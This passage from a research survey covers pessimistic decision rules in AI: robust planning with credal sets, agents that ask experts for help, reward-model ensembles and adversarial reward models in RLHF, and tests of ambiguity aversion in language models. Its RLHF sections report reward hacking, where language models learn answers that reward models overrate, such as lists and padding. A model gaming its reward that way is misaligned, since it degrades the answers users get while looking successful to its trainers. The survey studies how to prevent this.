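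The same paper's driving experiment, which has a short, hazardous road and a safe detour, is also offline and uses explicit credal sets. An agent that treated the recorded crash rates as the true rates and maximised expected reward crashed on about 27% of its drives. Planning for the worst tenth of outcomes didn't help when the records showed no crashes in the hazardous cells, because an estimated crash rate of zero leaves no bad outcomes to plan for. An agent that used the same rule with credal sets never crashed.

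The comparison shows that the sets were useful, but a sensible single prior might have worked too. A Bayesian agent wouldn't treat one safe visit as proof that a cell is harmless. If it started with a uniform prior over a cell's crash rate, then after $k$ safe visits it would put the probability of a crash on the next visit at $1/(k+2)$, which is one third after one visit and about 4.5% after twenty. After twenty safe visits to each hazardous cell, it would put the risk of a crash at about 13% on the short road and 2.5% on the detour. If it planned for the worst tenth of outcomes, it would also take the detour, because on the short road those outcomes would all be crashes.

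The experiment involved no distribution shift, since the car drove on the roads described in the records. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), an older study that uses explicit sets, also involved no shift. In its main test, a land manager decides each period whether to treat an area for an invasive species. The manager has limited data about how the species' population grows and wants a policy with a guaranteed minimum value.

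Russel and Petrik wanted guarantees that would hold 95% of the time. In the simulations, the guarantees from all the robust methods held every time, which suggests that the sets were wider than necessary. One reason is that the sets were rectangular, so the methods guarded against the worst case in every state at once. Another is that the methods divided the permitted 5% of failures among all the states and actions, so each set was allowed only a very small chance of failure. Russel and Petrik's own method shaped its sets around the errors that mattered for the decision. Its bounds were almost twice as tight as the next best, but they also held every time, so they were still too cautious.

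### Asking for help

None of the agents so far could ask someone else to make a decision. In theory, this option is very valuable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can make both its average regret and its rate of asking for help fall towards zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible, as long as it can apply what it learns to similar situations. Experiments with trained networks have been less encouraging, mainly because the networks ask for help at the wrong times.

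In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) also used CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and at any step could ask the expert what to do. In some versions, it asked when its network's choice of action was uncertain. In others, it asked when a separate program, trained to detect anomalies, flagged the scene as unusual.

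Agents did better with any kind of help than with none. Agents that asked when they were unsure about their next action mostly asked at the far right wall, after they had missed the coin. They rarely asked when the coin appeared in the middle of the level, which was the only thing that had changed since training. An agent that asked just as often, but at random times, did significantly better than these agents and about as well as those with the anomaly detector. Asking at random brought some help early in the level.

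Trinh and colleagues investigated why by training two further systems on the test levels themselves to learn when the agent should ask. A system given the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A system given only the agent's internal representation of the screen asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The agent's network apparently didn't represent the coin, because going right had always been enough in training. A credal set built from that network's outputs or embeddings would probably leave out the coin too, and changing the decision rule wouldn't fix this.

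*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, suggests that the problem is general. It compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments that included mazes, video games and robot arms. The agents had mastered their training tasks but had never worked with an expert before the test. The score included a penalty for every step the expert controlled, and Danesh and colleagues varied the penalty to represent users with different priorities.

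No method came first in more than three environments. Asking the expert at random, with a well-chosen frequency, was among the stronger methods. Simple measures of the network's confidence clearly beat the anomaly detector in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues also let a system learn when to ask by practising with the expert in the test environment, and this improved performance substantially in 10 of the 19. So a much better pattern of asking often existed, but the agents couldn't find it from their training alone.

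Statistical guarantees don't remove this difficulty. *INSIGHT* (2025) tested ways for a robot that follows spoken or written instructions to decide when to call for help. One was conformal prediction. After a distribution shift, which breaks its guarantees, it caught most of the cases where the robot needed help but raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was close to chance. The main alternative, which tracked how the robot's uncertainty changed over time, was somewhat better balanced but also got worse after the shift.

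Unlike the earlier experiments, these measured deference directly, by counting how often an agent asked for help. But none of the agents had a credal set or followed the maxmin rule. They asked when a score crossed a threshold, and a maxmin agent could use such a score only to set the width of its credal set. The experiments also don't show how an agent would react if a human interrupted without being asked.

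*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small pilot study in which an agent could request advice from a language model, within a budget, and store it for later. After a change in the environment, an agent that used a measure of uncertainty to decide when stored advice was out of date took 150 episodes to recover, while one that stored nothing took 92. But the comparison provides little evidence about the two methods, because both agents had used nearly all of their advice budget before the change and asked for help only once or twice afterwards. The plan had been to reserve part of the budget for after the change, and an agent meant to ask for help in unfamiliar situations would need a similar reserve.

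## Experiments with language models

Most of the AI agents that people use are language models, and researchers have applied pessimism to them mainly in training. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. It gives each answer a score, and the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers imply a chance that people prefer A:

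$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A lead of 2 points means a chance of about 88%. The language model then learns to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

### High scores for bad answers

The reward model was trained only on the kinds of answers that people compared. Training the language model then pushes it towards other kinds, which creates a distribution shift. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of answer, the language model will tend to learn to produce it. The reward model's scores keep rising, but the answers improve only for a while and then get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

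In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and gave each answer the lowest score that any of them assigned, which amounts to the maxmin rule. The ambiguity here is about what people want, not about how the world works. An agent with a single prior that gave every reward model equal weight would average the scores instead. Comparing the two methods therefore tests maxmin against a single prior, using the same information.

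Suppose three reward models score three answers to a question, and people would in fact like the plain answer best.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Off topic | 12 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Correct but padded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Model 1 scores the off-topic answer far too high, which lifts that answer's average across the three models above the plain answer's. Ranking by the lowest score instead puts the plain answer ahead of the off-topic one. But all three models score the padded answer too high, so it ranks first by both the average and the lowest score.

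The lowest score is also meaningless unless the reward models share a zero point. People's comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for a question leaves its predictions unchanged. If model 1's scores were all 20 points lower, they would always be the lowest, and the off-topic answer would win with −8, against −17 for the plain answer and −14 for the padded one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

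### The first ensembles

Coste and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, using ensembles of five reward models. In place of human raters, a much larger reward model labelled the training comparisons and later scored the results. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

In one set of tests, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. With small reward models, ensembles improved results by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% when a quarter of the labels were flipped. There was no over-optimisation when each answer received the lowest score from the ensemble, but averaging the scores led to over-optimisation with the flipped labels.

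In the other tests, the language model learned from the scores by reinforcement learning. Using the lowest score reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the answers were noticeably worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, were less optimistic. They trained reward models mostly on people's comparisons of answers. For each model size, they pretrained five networks on general text, then fine-tuned each network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar answers. But when two from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

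On one of those tasks, summarising Reddit posts, summaries picked using a single reward model beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when the models shared a pretraining run and to 90% when they came from different runs. Using the lowest score did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores, though it slightly beat the average on summaries when the reward models were small. The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether maxmin beats a single prior here. Using the lowest score seems to help most when the individual reward models are poor.

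Neither rule can correct an error that every reward model in the ensemble makes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on an ensemble's average score, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, versus about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length. A model trained to be factually accurate wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. The reward models had all extended the same slight preferences far beyond the data. Ensembles of image classifiers have the same weakness.

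Using reward models from different developers may not fix this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested something similar by training a language model on the average verdict of four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different developers. Accuracy on school maths problems rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The paper didn't test training on the lowest of the four verdicts, which might have worked better if at least one evaluator's verdicts had fallen along with accuracy.

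### How pessimistic to be

Between the average and the lowest score lies a whole range of rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the less favourable reward models but pays a cost for doing so. The resulting score is

$$-\beta \log E\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over the reward models and $\beta$ sets the adversary's cost. As $\beta$ grows, the score approaches the average, and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest score. In the table, with $\beta = 1$, the plain answer scores 3.7 and the off-topic answer 1.8. The off-topic answer overtakes the plain one when $\beta$ is a little over 10.

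A common shortcut is to subtract a multiple of the variance of the reward models' scores from their average. With a multiple of 0.5, which worked best for Coste and colleagues, the off-topic answer scores about −7.3, although no reward model gave it less than 1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the reward models can produce a score below the lowest one. They still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, with the multiple set by $\beta$, because a handful of reward models gives too little information for the exact formula. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

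### Pessimistic training since 2025

An ensemble includes only the reward models that someone has trained. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) instead search for an unfavourable one. They start with an ordinary reward model and adjust it in small steps. At each step, a language model writes 64 answers, and the one that the reward model scores highest is selected. They then train the reward model to score such answers lower, relative to ordinary ones, while still predicting people's comparisons well. This should produce a reward model that fits the data but doesn't give high scores to tricks the data don't support.

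Having an adversary choose one reward model for all answers is closer to taking the worst case over a credal set than using an ensemble's lowest score is. The lowest score can come from a different ensemble member for each answer, as it could with a rectangular set.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with about a billion parameters. They measured how often another language model rated these models' summaries as better than ones people had written.

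| Reward model | With a penalty for drifting | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward model failed badly, while training on the pessimistic one worked well. But the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the best ordinary one, so pessimism was mostly a substitute for the penalty. Using both was worse than using either alone. The method did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training with the penalty and 95.0% for the best alternative. Its theoretical guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the reward model can represent the true reward function.

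Distributionally robust training applies pessimism to the questions users will ask. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train against the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training data. In practice, they reweight the examples in each small batch. In a batch of ten, each example normally has a weight of 10%. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the method moves all the weight from the two easiest examples to the hardest one, which then has a weight of 30%.

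The reward models were built on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and trained on 400,000 comparisons. They were tested on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

| $\rho$ | All categories | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
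| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The largest overall gain was 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, but difficult chat got worse. With wide sets, the reward model did no better than chance. Mandal and colleagues explain that the method then has to guard against too large a class of shifts. Mislabelled examples may also contribute, because they look hard, and a large $\rho$ lets a few of them dominate the batch.

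Wide sets did much less harm in direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. On MT-Bench, a test with unfamiliar questions, the score rose from 61.1% to 64.4% when $\rho$ was 0.4 and was still 62.5% when $\rho$ was 1. The score on familiar questions also rose, from 60.9% to 64.5%. Since the method is meant to prepare a model for unfamiliar questions, this suggests that some of the benefit came from giving more weight to hard examples. Reweighting also can't prepare a model for a question unlike any in its training data.

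Other methods apply pessimism to different things. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against changes in people's preferences. The approach was effective under such changes in the paper's experiments, but the paper leaves reward hacking to future work. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a language model against the least favourable reward model near the best fit to the data, and collects new comparisons during training. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies robust weights to stretches of text within an answer, and tests the method on maths and coding problems that differ from the training data.

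The language models in the experiments by Coste, Xu, Mandal and their colleagues had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Larger reward models make fewer errors, so pessimism may have less to correct. But a more capable language model may be better at finding the errors that remain.

### Betting on an unknown urn

Researchers have also tested whether language models show ambiguity aversion without being trained to use credal sets. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen questions from psychology to twelve language models released between 2022 and 2024. One question was based on Ellsberg's two-urn puzzle, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. You choose an urn for a bet on red, and then an urn for a bet on black. If you strictly prefer the known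 urn both times, no single probability fits your choices, because red and black in the unknown urn would both need a chance below one half.

Bini and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the ambiguity-averse answer every time. Across the questions about preferences, newer and larger models tended to answer more like people, perhaps because of their training on human feedback. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who maximises expected utility made its answers only slightly less human-like.

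This unanimity is less impressive than it looks. The models are now old, and because the puzzle is famous, they had probably read about it and about how people answer. Repeating one question 100 times shows that the answer is stable for that wording, but not that the model would choose the same way in a new setting. A model that rated the urns equally and broke ties by picking the urn with known odds would also give this answer.

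*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. One prompt offers a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. The model wins $30 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn is red, and it must reply with one of the two options. The researchers varied the wording, the prize and the order of the options. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more consistently than people do.

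Only red wins in this version, so a single prior could explain the choice of the known urn, such as one that puts the chance of red in the unknown urn at 49%. A more informative test would remove red balls from the known urn. A maxmin agent with a wide enough set of probabilities would still choose that urn, but an agent that was only breaking a tie would switch as soon as it had one fewer red ball.

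When the odds were known and the smaller Qwen3 model reasoned before answering, it accepted a gamble almost exactly when the gamble had a higher expected value than the sure payment. So it was neutral about known risks but avoided unknown ones, as a maxmin agent would if it valued each additional unit of money equally. Soares objected to this pattern in such agents.

The models' caution also depended on things unrelated to the urns. One version of Olmo 3 chose mostly by the order of the options, which made it appear indifferent to ambiguity. Asking the smaller Qwen3 model to feel sad made it choose the known urn slightly more often. When Tak and colleagues instead produced "sadness" by altering the model's internal activity, it chose the known urn less often. In the gambles with known odds, a prompt about fear made the same model refuse almost every gamble, and a prompt about anger made it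 accept some bad ones.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models' economic choices change with how someone presents the options. If the order of the options or a remark about mood can change what a model does, its ambiguity aversion is a poor basis for safety, even if it usually leads to the right choice.

### Stating doubt and acting on it

A language model can report that it is very uncertain without acting on that uncertainty. Suppose a contract earns 10 points if the model completes a task and loses 10 if it fails, declining earns nothing, and the model puts its chance of success between 40% and 90%. The contract's worst-case expected value is −2 points, so a model that reports this range and then accepts isn't following the maxmin rule.

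*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) examines whether models' decisions fit their stated confidence. Models estimate their chance of succeeding at a contract and decide whether to accept it. Their decisions fit if they accept only when the estimate is above some threshold, which may depend on how much money the model has. The paper warns that a model might not use its stated confidence when it decides. Each estimate is a single probability, so the test can't show how a model would act on a range of probabilities.

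When a language model is trained with a set of reward models, the set affects which answers it learns to give, but the finished model, like the mouse trained against high regret, has no credal set to use. Pessimistic training may make a language model avoid answers whose quality was doubtful during training, but it won't necessarily recognise a new situation as unfamiliar or ask for help there. The training experiments measured how good the answers were, or how well the models predicted people's preferences. In the urn experiments, the models had to choose between bets and couldn't ask what was in the urn. So neither group tested whether pessimism makes a language model defer.

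Training a model on the lowest score from several reward models could encourage it to ask clarifying questions. Suppose three reward models give a confident guess scores of 9, 5 and 1, and each give a clarifying question a 4. Training on the average would reward guessing more, by 5 to 4, while training on the lowest score would reward asking more, by 4 to 1. But if the reward models also disagree about the question, and give it 8, 4 and 0, training on the lowest score would reward guessing more, by 1 to 0. Developers who want this kind of training to encourage questions would therefore need clear data on when people like a model to ask.
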